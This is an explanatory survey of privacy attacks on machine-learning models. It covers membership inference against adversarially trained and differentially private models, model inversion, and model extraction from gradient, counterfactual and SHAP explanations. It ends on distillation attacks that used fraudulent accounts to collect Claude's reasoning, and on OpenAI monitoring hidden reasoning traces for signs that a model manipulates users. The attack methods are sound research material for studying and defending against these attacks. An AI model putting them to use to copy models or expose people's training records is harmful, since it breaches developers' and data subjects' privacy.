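Fairness constraints can expose people in the training data by making a model fit a few difficult records more closely. Adversarial training requires a closer fit to every record, because the model has to keep its answer constant in a region around each training example. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, tested whether this closer fit helps membership attackers.

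They trained image classifiers with six defences. Three train on altered images: standard adversarial training with PGD, a variant that penalizes large alterations instead of capping them, and TRADES. The other three minimize a calculated upper bound on the loss over all permitted alterations, which makes the robustness provable. The images came from Yale Face (38 people under different lighting), Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10.

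The main attack guesses that a picture was in the training data if the model's confidence in the correct label exceeds a threshold. Song and colleagues measured that confidence on the original picture, on a version altered by PGD and, for the provable defences, in the calculated worst case. They chose the most accurate threshold each time and reported the attack's advantage (twice its accuracy, minus one).

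| Data | Ordinary model: attack accuracy / advantage | Most exposed robust model: attack accuracy / advantage | Increase in advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yale Face | 55.9% / 11.7% | 76.1% / 52.1% (provable defence) | 4.5 times |
| Fashion-MNIST | 57.1% / 14.2% | 64.5% / 29.0% (PGD training) | 2 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.4% / 14.9% | 75.7% / 51.3% (PGD training) | 3.5 times |

The effect also appears in data other than images. On smartphone motion readings used to tell whether someone is walking or sitting, adversarial training raised the advantage from 10.7% to 20.3%.

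### Where the leak comes from

Adversarial training makes a network stable around its training examples, but much of that stability does not carry over to new ones. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 96.1% of its training images correctly under attack, but only 46.6% of new images. An attacker could alter each candidate image with PGD and guess that it was in the training set if the network still classifies it correctly. This rule is right for 96.1% of training images and 53.4% of other images, or 74.7% on average, close to the 75.7% that Song and colleagues achieved with their best threshold. The rule is useless against the ordinary network, which misclassifies every altered image, whether or not the original was in its training set.

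To test whether the leakage changes with this gap, they varied the share of training images they altered and the size of the alterations. The table gives robust accuracy at each network's own attack limit.

| Share of training images altered | Attack limit | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, new images | Gap, in points | Membership attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 0% | 0 | 57.4% |
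| Half | 8/255 | 75.9% | 43.2% | 32.6 | 67.2% |
| Three quarters | 8/255 | 88.3% | 45.7% | 42.7 | 72.2% |
| All | 8/255 | 96.1% | 46.6% | 49.5 | 75.7% |
| All | 4/255 | 99.9% | 70.0% | 29.9 | 72.4% |
| All | 2/255 | 100% | 82.2% | 17.8 | 66.5% |

The attack works better as the gap widens, both when more images are altered and when the limit grows. But the gap doesn't fully explain the leakage, since the network trained with a limit of 4/255 leaked more than the one trained on data in which half the images were altered, even though its gap was slightly smaller.

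Song and colleagues also removed a few training images at a time, retrained the network and compared its confidence in the missing images. The robust network's confidence changed more than the ordinary one's, so each image had more influence on it. The leak varied by class. Their strongest attack, which pushes each image towards every wrong label in turn, correctly judged whether an image was in the training data for 91% of cats and 69% of cars. Cats are also the class that adversarial training protects least against altered inputs.

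A defence does not cause this leak if the model trained with it fits its training data badly. On Fashion-MNIST, models trained with the three provable defences classified only 75% to 90% of their training images correctly. Membership attacks on these models were right at most 53% of the time, less often than attacks on the ordinary network.

### Does the leak survive when overfitting is reduced?

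Song and colleagues added a penalty that makes the network's raw outputs on altered images resemble its outputs on the originals. On Fashion-MNIST, this cut the gap in robust accuracy between training and new images from 28.9 points to 2.9. The membership attack's accuracy fell from 64.5% to 51.5%, below the 57.1% for the undefended network. Robust accuracy on new images rose from 68.1% to 78.7%, while clean accuracy fell by four points. On Yale Face, the penalty only halved the gap, and the attack's advantage remained more than twice what it was against the undefended network.

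These results suggest that the conflict comes from robustness that does not generalize, rather than from robustness itself. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) survey such side effects in *SoK* and conjecture that overfitting and memorization cause many of them.

Hayes (2020), in *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning*, proved that adversarial training can increase or decrease overfitting. In the proof, each feature has a normal distribution with mean $+\mu$ or $-\mu$, depending on the label, and standard deviation $\sigma$. The leak is measured by the loss gap, the difference between a linear classifier's average loss on new records and on its $n$ training records. Dividing Hayes's formula for adversarial training with limit $r$ by the one for ordinary training gives

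$$\frac{G_{\text{robust}}}{G_{\text{ordinary}}} = e^{-nr(r+2\mu)/2\sigma^2} + e^{-nr(r-2\mu)/2\sigma^2} - 1.$$

With $\mu = \sigma = 1$ and $r = 0.5$, the ratio is 0.99 for one record and 5.6 for five. Both gaps shrink towards zero as the training set grows, but the ordinary classifier's gap shrinks faster. With $r = 2\mu$, the robust classifier always has the smaller gap. However, a change that large turns a typical example of one class into a typical example of the other, and Hayes concedes that the result is no longer an adversarial example in the usual sense.

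Hayes found a similar pattern in CIFAR-10 networks at the usual limit of 8/255. With 200 to 500 training images, the robust networks leaked less than ordinary ones. With more images both leaked less, but the ordinary networks improved faster and could end up leaking less than the robust ones. These experiments used at most 50,000 images. The leading robust networks trained on hundreds of millions of generated images, which should make them much less able to memorize any single one.

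Recent work on membership attacks supports the link between leakage and overfitting. Jebreel and Sánchez found that LiRA's success closely follows the ratio between a model's loss on new records and its loss on training records. *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (2026) reports that narrowing the gap between training and test performance consistently made attacks less successful. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion in *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning*, but their benchmark trained models with ordinary gradient descent and DP-SGD, so it is only indirect evidence about adversarial training.

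In the benchmark, a confidence threshold like the one Song and colleagues used was right 82% of the time on CIFAR-100, compared with 74% for LiRA with five shadow models, so their attacks were probably not weak on average. But when Chen and colleagues allowed only 0.1% of non-members to be misidentified as members, the threshold identified just 9% of members. Song and colleagues report only average accuracy, so the 4.5-fold increase does not show how many members an attacker could identify with confidence. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats*, argue that membership attacks are a weak threat under realistic conditions, and that relying on them leads developers to sacrifice too much accuracy.

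### Rebuilding faces from a robust model

Reducing overfitting may not prevent another kind of leak. In model inversion, an attacker who has a face-recognition model's parameters uses an image generator to search for a face that the model confidently identifies as a particular person from its training data. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, found that a network that had memorized randomly assigned labels resisted this attack, while networks trained with more than 97% of each picture's pixels deleted were still vulnerable to it.

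Torp and colleagues attribute the leak to the kind of features a model uses. Robust features tend to be visible to people, so an attacker can rebuild a recognizable face from a model that relies on them. Brittle features can identify the same person without looking like anything a person would recognize. Three existing defences against inversion made networks easier to fool with adversarial examples, and a linear formula based on robust accuracy closely predicted how much each network leaked ($R^2 = 0.95$). When Torp and colleagues reversed adversarial training so that a network relied more on brittle features, the share of rebuilt faces that a separate classifier recognized fell from 84% to 6.5%, but the network also became easier to fool.

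The formula failed at first on newer defences and on adversarially trained networks, which seemed to leak much less than it predicted. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026) traced much of the difference to weak tests. Changing the attack's loss function and raising its learning rate tenfold increased the recognition rate for one defence from 10.5% to 69.2%. For one adversarially trained network, a standard classifier recognized 43% of the rebuilt faces, while an adversarially trained classifier recognized 90% of them. With both the stronger attack and the adversarially trained classifier, the fit of the original formula to the wider set of models improved from 0.32 to 0.74, where 1 would be perfect.

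This does not show that adversarial training makes inversion much worse in practice. The improved attack already succeeded for 97% of faces on an undefended network, which leaves little room for an increase. There is stronger evidence that defending against inversion reduces robustness.

### Are differentially private models easier to fool?

DP-SGD protects training records, but it may change how a model responds to altered inputs. *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models* (Bu and Zhang, 2022) cites experiments by Tursynbek and colleagues (2020) and by Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021) in which private models were easier to fool than non-private ones on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

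Some private models only look robust. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Boenisch et al., 2021) found that private networks had more gradients equal to exactly zero. PGD then fails even if a small change would fool the network, as it did when rounding errors inflated older robustness figures. An attack that does not need the network's own gradient may still find that change. Boenisch and colleagues attribute this to an unfavourable combination of noise, high clipping limits and network design.

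Bu and Zhang argue that private models looked fragile because researchers had tuned them for clean accuracy. The clipping limit and the learning rate do not affect $\varepsilon$, so a developer can change them without weakening the privacy guarantee. Bu and Zhang took a network pretrained on public ImageNet images and trained only its last layer on CIFAR-10. They tuned the settings for either clean accuracy or robustness and tested the models with a 20-step PGD attack.

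| Training | Settings tuned for | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 4/255 | Robust accuracy, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Clean accuracy | 94.6% | 16.0% | 0% |
| DP, $\varepsilon = 2$ | Clean accuracy | 92.9% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Ordinary | Robustness | 94.3% | 53.6% | 8.1% |
| DP, $\varepsilon = 2$ | Robustness | 89.7% | 68.9% | 39.6% |
| Adversarial (limit 2/255) | Robustness | 93.4% | 83.1% | 67.0% |
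| DP, $\varepsilon = 2$, and adversarial (limit 2/255) | Robustness | 90.5% | 75.6% | 53.6% |

The private model is easier to fool than the ordinary one when the settings are tuned for clean accuracy, as the earlier studies found, but harder to fool when they are tuned for robustness. At $\varepsilon = 2$ and a limit of 2/255, raising the learning rate alone from $2^{-6}$ to $2^{-1}$ increased clean accuracy from 89.5% to 92.7% and cut robust accuracy from 81.0% to 27.0%.

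Clipping can help robustness for the same reason that it can hurt fairness. In the earlier example of a compact class and a spread-out class, the most accurate cut-off was −0.34 and the most robust was −0.08, closer to the spread-out class. In ordinary training, the large errors of the spread-out class pull the cut-off away from that class's centre. If the clipping limit is so small that every gradient ends up the same length, large errors no longer pull harder than small ones, and the cut-off settles nearer the robust position. Bu and Zhang proved that, for data of this kind, if a private classifier's cut-off lies between the two positions, any classifier with better clean accuracy is less robust. The theorem covers linear classifiers in which training adjusts only the cut-off.

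Its closest practical counterpart is the last-layer training in the table. When Bu and Zhang trained a whole network to detect smiles in face photographs, robust accuracy at 2/255 was about 1%, with or without DP. They had not tuned those settings for robustness, and doing so might have improved the result. They also tested their CIFAR-10 model with several attacks, including a stronger version of PGD from AutoAttack, and its robust accuracy barely changed. All of these attacks use gradients, so the tests are weaker evidence against hidden gradients than a test with a gradient-free attack would be.

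### Training with both protections

The last row of the table shows Bu and Zhang's best result with both protections at $\varepsilon = 2$. Adding DP to adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 3 points and robust accuracy at 4/255 by 7.5 points. At $\varepsilon = 8$, the combined model reached 91.7% clean and 78.6% robust accuracy. These figures depend on features learned from public images, which need no privacy protection, and would probably be much lower for a network trained entirely on private data.

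The methods are simple to combine in principle. At each step, the training program replaces Ana's record with its worst permitted alteration, computes the gradient on the altered record, clips it, and adds noise to the sum of the clipped gradients. But the combination requires a lot of computation. Ten steps of PGD require ten gradient calculations per record before the training step itself, and DP-SGD then computes a separate parameter gradient for each record, which is also slow.

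The privacy accounting depends on how the altered records enter the sum. If Ana's altered record replaces the original and depends only on her data and the current model, she still contributes one gradient of length at most $C$, and $\varepsilon$ does not change. If the program adds the altered record as an extra training example and clips the two gradients separately, her contribution can reach $2C$. The developer must then double the noise or accept a weaker guarantee. If the procedure amounts to adding Gaussian noise once, leaving the noise unchanged would raise $\varepsilon$ from 2 to about 4.4 at $\delta = 10^{-5}$. Averaging the gradients of all versions of Ana's record before clipping keeps her contribution to at most $C$. This accounting does not cover alterations computed jointly for several people, because Ana's data could then affect other people's gradients too.

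### Using noise to prove robustness

The mathematics of DP can also prove that a classifier is robust. Instead of hiding one record in a training set, the developer hides a small change to one input by adding random noise to it. Suppose that for any two pictures $x$ and $x'$ that differ by at most $r$, the noise satisfies the $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ condition, so no outcome is much more likely for one picture than for the other. The classifier gives each class $k$ a score between 0 and 1, and $E_k(x)$ is the average of that score over the noise. The DP condition then also limits the averages:

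$$E_k(x) \le e^{\varepsilon} E_k(x') + \delta.$$

Let $a$ be the class with the highest average score for the original picture. Rearranging the inequality gives the lowest score that $a$ can have after an attack, and swapping $x$ and $x'$ gives the highest score that any other class $b$ can have:

$$E_a(x') \ge e^{-\varepsilon}\big(E_a(x) - \delta\big), \qquad E_b(x') \le e^{\varepsilon} E_b(x) + \delta.$$

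If the lower limit for $a$ is above the upper limit for every other class, no change of size $r$ can alter the decision. Take two classes with average scores of 0.8 and 0.2, and noise with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.01$. After any permitted change, the leading class still scores at least 0.48 and the other at most 0.34, so the decision stays the same. With scores of 0.7 and 0.3, the limits are 0.42 and 0.50, so the decision is not guaranteed, although an attack might still fail. In practice the developer estimates the averages from many noisy copies of the picture, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. A larger $r$ requires more noise, which makes the picture harder to classify.

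This guarantee does not protect Ana's privacy. Bu and Zhang point out that it applies the tools of DP to an input's pixels, not to training records. Song and colleagues tested a defence of this type, which adds a layer of noise to the network, and found that it also made membership attacks more accurate.

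## Can explanations be used to copy a model or identify its training data?

Most of the attacks on training data described so far use a model's scores. A lender that also explains its decisions gives attackers another source of information, which can help them copy the model or find out whose records were used to train it.

### Copying a linear model

Suppose the lender's credit model is a logistic regression with 1,000 features. It gives an applicant $x$ the score

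$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad \ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot x + b,$$

where $w$ contains one weight per feature and $b$ is a constant. Every score an attacker obtains gives one linear equation in 1,001 unknowns, so 1,001 scores for randomly chosen applications determine the whole model. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, described this attack.

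If the lender also releases a gradient explanation, the attacker sees the gradient of the score, which for this model is $p(1-p)\,w$. With a score of 0.8, the attacker divides every entry by $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$, so an entry of −0.032 for debts means a weight of −0.2. The attacker can then solve for $b$ using the same score, so a single request reveals all the model's parameters.

Providing the gradient reduces the number of requests an attacker needs, but the attacker could get the same information from the scores. For a model with 1,000 features, an attacker can estimate one gradient from 1,001 scores by changing one feature at a time. For a credit model with 20 features, this takes only 21 scores.

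### Small neural networks

Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, extended the attack to networks with one layer of $h$ hidden units and $d$ inputs:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{h} w_i \max(A_i \cdot x,\, 0)$$

Each unit is active on one side of a flat boundary and outputs zero on the other. Between boundaries, the gradient of $f$ is constant. When the input crosses the boundary of unit $i$, the gradient changes by $\pm w_iA_i$, which gives all of that unit's weights except for their sign. The attack draws a random line through the input space and uses binary search to find each point where the gradient jumps. It then uses another $2h$ scores to determine the signs.

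Milli and colleagues proved that an attacker who receives gradient explanations can, with high probability, recover the exact function of a network with one hidden layer of $h$ units, using on the order of $h \log h$ queries. A network with 784 inputs and 100 hidden units has 78,500 parameters. An attacker who gets one number per query needs roughly that many queries, but a gradient and a score together give 785 numbers, so about 100 queries could be enough in principle. The proof requires exact gradients and hidden units with linearly independent weights, so there can't be more hidden units than inputs.

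For deeper networks, Milli and colleagues trained a copy to match the original's outputs and gradients. On handwritten digits, the copy of a small convolutional network reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries using outputs alone. The same design on CIFAR-10 took 100 gradient queries instead of 10,000. For two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients cut the number of queries only about tenfold. Gradients helped very little when the attacker used a ResNet-18 to imitate a VGG11.

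Attackers could copy a model about as well from SmoothGrad explanations, which average the gradients of several noisy versions of the input, as from raw gradients. They could also do so without real images. With random noise as input, 10 gradient queries produced a digit classifier with 84% accuracy, while 10,000 output queries produced one with 71%.

### Copying from counterfactuals

A lender is more likely to tell an applicant what would have changed the decision than to send a list of gradients. In *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) tested whether these counterfactual explanations are enough to copy a model. For each record the attacker submits, they receive a decision and a counterfactual, which gives them two labelled records on opposite sides of the decision boundary. They then train a new network on these records. The table shows how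 often the copy agreed with the original network on new records.

| Data | Counterfactuals, 250 requests | Counterfactuals, 1,000 requests | Decisions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 92% | 94–95% | 81% (8,059 requests) |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 90–91% | 92–94% | 71% or 85% (1,192 requests) |
| Credit card default | 98% | 98–99% | 89% (4,948 requests) |

The last column is a weak baseline. On Adult and the credit card data, copies trained on decisions alone agreed with the original equally often, to two decimals, whether the attacker knew the original's architecture or tried several others. Their accuracy on Adult was 76%, close to a constant classifier's, so these copies probably gave the same answer for every input. Aïvodji and colleagues point out that counterfactuals balance the two classes automatically, but an attacker who has only decisions could balance them too.

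The experiment therefore exaggerates the advantage of counterfactuals, but it still shows that a few hundred requests can produce a close copy. Knowing the architecture did not significantly help the attacker. An attacker who knew only the separate distribution of each feature still reached 93% agreement on Adult with 1,000 requests. With records drawn uniformly at random, agreement fell to 84–86%. Returning several varied counterfactuals per request gives an applicant more options to act on, but it also increased agreement.

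An attacker can use counterfactual explanations to copy a decision tree exactly. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, describe an attack that divides the space of possible applicants into regions. Suppose a tree uses two features, income and debts, each scaled from 0 to 1. The attacker asks about the middle point, (0.5, 0.5), and learns that its counterfactual, the closest applicant with a different decision, is at (0.5, 0.4). The tree must have a threshold at 0.4 on debts. The attacker splits the space there and asks about the middle of each part, and stops dividing a region when it contains no counterfactual, which means that everyone in it gets the same decision.

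The finished copy gives the same output as the original on every possible input. The method also works for random forests, because a single tree can represent any forest's decisions. It needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than the earlier exact attack on decision trees, which worked only if the service revealed which leaf of the tree each applicant reached.

The worst case is much less favourable to the attacker. If feature $i$ has $s_i$ thresholds and the thresholds divide the space into a full grid, the formulas of Khouna and colleagues give $2\prod_i (s_i+1) - 1$ queries. That is 31 queries for two features with three thresholds each, but about 2.1 million for ten such features. Real models can need far fewer queries than this worst case. In tests on random forests, the number of queries grew more slowly than the number of nodes.

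The attack also relies on a strong assumption, that the service returns the closest counterfactual within any region the attacker specifies. Returning approximate counterfactuals would break the guarantee, but it could help the simpler attack. Khouna and colleagues found that copies trained on approximate counterfactuals were better than copies trained on the closest ones, probably because the approximate ones were more varied.

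### Comparing explanation types

*SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, 13 of them on copying models. The table gives examples of how the main types of explanation help attackers.

| Explanation | What the attacker gains | Example of a result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The direction in which to adjust the copy | A copied photo classifier reached 81% accuracy after 2.5 million requests instead of 20 million |
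| Counterfactual | A record just across the boundary | About 93% agreement on Adult after 1,000 requests |
| LIME or SHAP scores | Which features to vary next | A close copy of a logistic regression on breast cancer data after 100 requests; no use for image pixels |
| Map of important image regions | Another output for the copy to match | Accuracy 1.3 points higher on handwritten digits and 9.3 points higher on CIFAR-10 than with predictions alone |

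Oksuz and colleagues warn that these results cannot be ranked on a single scale, because the attackers start with different knowledge and copy different models. The 2.5 million requests were for an attacker with no real images copying a deep network, while the 100 requests were for a simple model of tabular data. Requests are not equivalent either, since one request for a LIME explanation makes the service evaluate its model many times. A competitor can also train a copy of a language model to match its explanations as well as its answers, using reasoning traces, the intermediate text that the model writes before its final answer.

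### Finding training records

Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, tested whether a gradient explanation reveals that a record was in the training data. Their attack computes the variance of the explanation's entries and classifies the record as training data if the variance is low.

This happens because training pushes the decision boundary away from the training records. Far from the boundary, small changes to a record barely affect the score, so every entry of the gradient is close to zero. In the logistic regression above, the gradient is $p(1-p)\,w$. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.0099 for an applicant with a score of 0.99 and 0.24 for one with a score of 0.6, so the second applicant's explanation is about 24 times as large even though the weights are the same. A model that has memorized Ana's record will tend to be very confident about her, which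 makes her explanation small.

Shokri and colleagues attacked networks trained on six datasets, with equal numbers of members and outsiders.

| Data | Features | Accuracy on training / new records | Did the attack beat guessing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping histories | 600 | 100% / 75% | Yes |
| Texas hospital stays | 6,170 | 98% / 52% | Yes |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 93% / 53% | No |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 97% / 29% | No |
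| Diabetes patients | 127 | 64% / 61% | No |
| Adult | 104 | 85% / 85% | No |

The last two networks had barely overfitted, and attacks using the loss failed on them too. The image networks had overfitted badly, but gradients varied so much from picture to picture that their variance was a poor indicator of membership. On artificial data, gradient size was almost unrelated to membership with 100 features or fewer and became informative at around 1,000 to 10,000 features. A typical credit model, with a few dozen features and little overfitting, resembles the cases where the attack failed.

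Even where the attack worked, the explanation added nothing to the prediction and the loss, since an attack that combined all three did no better than the strongest one alone. In the logistic regression, anyone who sees the score can already compute the factor $p(1-p)$. The explanation helps reveal whether a record was in the training data mainly when the service hides its scores.

Attacks on LIME and SmoothGrad did no better than guessing. Both describe the model's behaviour around a record more than at the record itself. Shokri and colleagues consider this a possible flaw, because if a model has memorized a person's label, a faithful explanation should reflect that. The evidence on LIME is limited, though. Because LIME is slow, they tested it on models with only 1,000 training records, and in that test the gradient attack also failed on the shopping data.

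Explanations that list the training records with the most influence on a decision are much riskier. A training record often strongly influences its own prediction, so an attacker can test whether someone's record was used in training by submitting it and checking whether the explanation lists it. With logistic regressions trained on 2,000 records, 63% of the diabetes patients and 21% of the people in the Adult dataset appeared among the five most influential records for their own case. Children under ten made up only 0.2% of the patients, but all of them appeared among the five.

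Counterfactuals can also reveal whether a record was in the training data, because training records tend to lie further from the decision boundary. Oksuz and colleagues report that an attack based on that distance identified 5.1% of training records in HELOC, a set of home-equity credit records, while wrongly flagging 1% of records not used for training. On several models trained on Adult and diabetes data, the attack performed close to random guessing.

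### What the defences reduce

In *DeepLeak*, Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026) used a stronger attack on 15 explanation methods for image classifiers, then tried to make the explanations leak less. They changed the settings of methods that have them, such as the number of image regions LIME uses. For plain gradients, they limited extreme values, set small ones to zero and added noise. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 training images that the attack identified when it wrongly flagged 0.1% of images not used in training. Guessing would identify 0.1%.

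| Explanation | Default | Adjusted explanation | Model trained with DP-SGD | Effect of adjusting on the explanation's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 5.2% | 0.1% | 0.3% | −51% |
| SmoothGrad | 10.4% | 0.8% | 0.2% | −22% |
| Integrated gradients | 4.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | +0.4% |
| SHAP | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | −1% |
| LIME | 10.3% | 0.1% | 0% | −4% |

If the default figures are right, LIME and SmoothGrad seemed safe only because the earlier attack was weak. But those figures depend on assumptions that favour the attacker. The attacker already had some of the training images. Without that overlap, the attack identified 5.7% of members for SmoothGrad and 4.6% for LIME. The attacker also practised on members and non-members from different sources. When both came from the same source, the attack identified at most 0.5% of members for any of the seven methods tested.

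The DP results give another reason for doubt. For Gaussian noise with $\varepsilon = 9$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, an attacker who wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members can identify at most about 10% of members. On a traffic-sign classifier trained with DP-SGD at that budget, the attack identified 18.5% of members from LIME explanations. LIME uses only the model's scores, so the DP guarantee should cover it. Something other than membership, such as a difference between the member and non-member images, probably helped the attack.

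Ben Hmida and colleagues report that adjusting the explanations reduced leakage by 46.5% to 95% while reducing the explanations' utility by at most 3.3% on average. They measured utility by sensitivity, which is how much an explanation changes when the picture changes slightly, and counted lower sensitivity as better, so the 3.3% is not a loss of fidelity. By that measure, a method that gave every picture the same explanation would score perfectly. On CIFAR-100, the adjustments made plain gradients 98.7% less sensitive, which could mean that the explanations became more stable or that they hardly depended on the picture any more. They also considered a fidelity measure but dropped it because its scale varied too much between methods, so the loss of fidelity is unknown.

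In the same experiments, DP-SGD reduced the models' utility by 10% on CIFAR-10, 8% on CIFAR-100 and 2.5% on traffic signs, at $\varepsilon$ between 8 and 10. It can also change the explanations. But any explanation computed only from the private model and the applicant's own record keeps DP-SGD's privacy guarantee for the training data.

Some explanation methods also use private data directly, for example by fitting a local formula to real customers' records. Oksuz and colleagues describe a method by Patel, Shokri and Zick (2022) that adds DP noise at this step. Each such explanation uses some of the privacy budget. By simple addition, 100 explanations at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ each total 10. To keep the total lower, a lender must add more noise, answer fewer requests or use the budget more efficiently.

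DP training does little to prevent copying, because it hides individual records and not the model's overall behaviour. Adding DP to the program that generates counterfactuals can help. According to the survey, experiments by Ezzeddine and colleagues found that this reduced the copy's agreement with the original towards the level reached without counterfactuals, but made the counterfactuals somewhat less useful. In later experiments on brain recordings, the same group found that counterfactuals raised the accuracy of a membership attack from 58% to 77%, and that DP reduced the leak but also made the model less useful. Cruder noise may achieve very little. One simple method of perturbing image explanations changed the copies' accuracy by less than 0.7 points.

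### Would limits on access be enough?

Oksuz and colleagues found that many studies do not isolate what the explanation adds, because they also change other parts of the attack. Liu and colleagues (2024), for example, used explanations to decide which parts of a picture to alter, and identified 2.2% to 3.7% of the CIFAR-100 images used in training at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. But a version of the attack that used no explanations was also much better than older attacks.

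An attacker's gain from explanations also depends on what the lender already releases. If the lender releases exact scores, a gradient explanation of a 20-feature linear model saves the attacker 20 requests and adds nothing to a membership attack. If it releases only approvals and refusals, the explanation may be the attacker's most informative source.

Limiting the number of requests would block attacks that need millions of them, but not one that needs 250. In the experiments of Aïvodji and colleagues, no request depends on the answer to another, so an attacker can send them all at once or spread them over many accounts. The requests can also look like ordinary applications. A comparison website could gather similar material by asking 250 applicants to share their forms and the lender's replies.

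Unlike a public prediction service, a lender can check that each application concerns a real person. This would stop attacks that rely on invented applicants, including the exact attack on decision trees. But if the lender publishes scores, withdrawing the explanations would not be a complete defence, because an attacker who can get enough scores can compute LIME explanations without the lender's help.

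Access limits also don't protect reports that the lender has already sent out. For a linear model, the SHAP contribution of a feature is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. Suppose the average income is 30,000 euros, the model adds 0.01 to the score for every 1,000 euros, and Ana's report gives her income a contribution of +0.20. Anyone with the report and a copy of the model can work out that she earns 50,000 euros. Oksuz and colleagues cite a similar attack, which used approximate SHAP values to estimate customers' data on commercial services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. DP training would not protect Ana here, because her application was never in the training data. The lender would have to store and share her report as carefully as her application.

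## Why do AI companies hide their models' reasoning?

A lender can make its model harder to copy by explaining less, and the largest sellers of language models already make the same tradeoff. A model's reasoning trace, the text it writes before its final answer, could help customers follow and check the work, but competitors could also use it to train a rival model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google therefore show customers only a summary of the trace, or nothing.

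### Why traces are good training data

In distillation, a developer trains one model, called the student, on the outputs of a more capable one, called the teacher. Companies often distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The student usually learns to predict the teacher's text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For a question $q$ and a text of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, training lowers the loss

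$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid q, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token.

If the teacher's text is just "408", the student has to learn to get from "17 × 24" to 408 in one step. If the text is "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408", each step is easy, and the student also learns how to break up such a problem. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can do only a limited amount of computation before each token, so it can't solve some problems without intermediate steps.

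### What the companies say

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and hid its reasoning traces from the start. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the company cites competitive advantage and monitoring as reasons. It wants to be able to check traces for signs that a model is manipulating users. This requires that the model be free to write anything, so OpenAI does not train the traces to follow its policies, and it does not want customers to see text that may break them. It concedes that hiding the traces has disadvantages and tries to make up for them by training the model to repeat useful ideas from the traces in its answer.

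Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, but the Claude 4 models return summaries, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026). In its documentation page *Extended thinking*, Anthropic justifies the summaries as a way to prevent misuse. In newer documentation, Anthropic says that developers never see the raw reasoning and that many models omit even the summary by default.

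Anthropic is concerned about distillation by competitors. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reports that three Chinese companies collected over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, and reported that several companies had obtained full traces despite the summaries.

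These are Anthropic's own counts and attributions, and the number of exchanges does not show how much the other companies' models improved. Some of the exchanges had nothing to do with traces. DeepSeek, for example, used Claude to grade answers, which hiding Claude's reasoning does not prevent. Small campaigns can also matter. A blog commentary, rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), reports that Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects about 10,000 or more transcripts and they bring a real improvement in coding, hacking or biology tasks.

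### How much do summaries protect?

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, compared what student models learn from a teacher model's answers, summaries and full traces. The teacher was DeepSeek-R1, which publishes its traces, and the students were a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The researchers also tested rebuilt traces, written by another model to fit the teacher's answer and summary. That model was trained on the traces of a much weaker system. JEEBench contains physics, chemistry and mathematics problems, and MATH500 contains competition mathematics.

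| Student trained on | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, JEEBench | Qwen, MATH500 | Llama, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 28.3% | 16.6% | 71.2% | 42.1% |
| Answers | 21.6% | 17.2% | 61.0% | 44.0% |
| Summaries and answers | 24.0% | 18.2% | 63.0% | 45.8% |
| Rebuilt traces and answers | 36.3% | 24.2% | 71.8% | 50.2% |
| Full traces and answers | 43.7% | 23.8% | 72.2% | 59.6% |

Summaries protected the teacher well against simple copying. Training on full traces raised Qwen's JEEBench score by 15 points, while training on summaries lowered it by 4. Rebuilt traces recovered about half of that gain, and they raised Llama's JEEBench score as much as the real traces did. Qwen gained almost nothing on MATH500 even from full traces, probably because its makers had already optimized it for that test. Llama got worse at programming problems with every kind of training data, including full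 traces.

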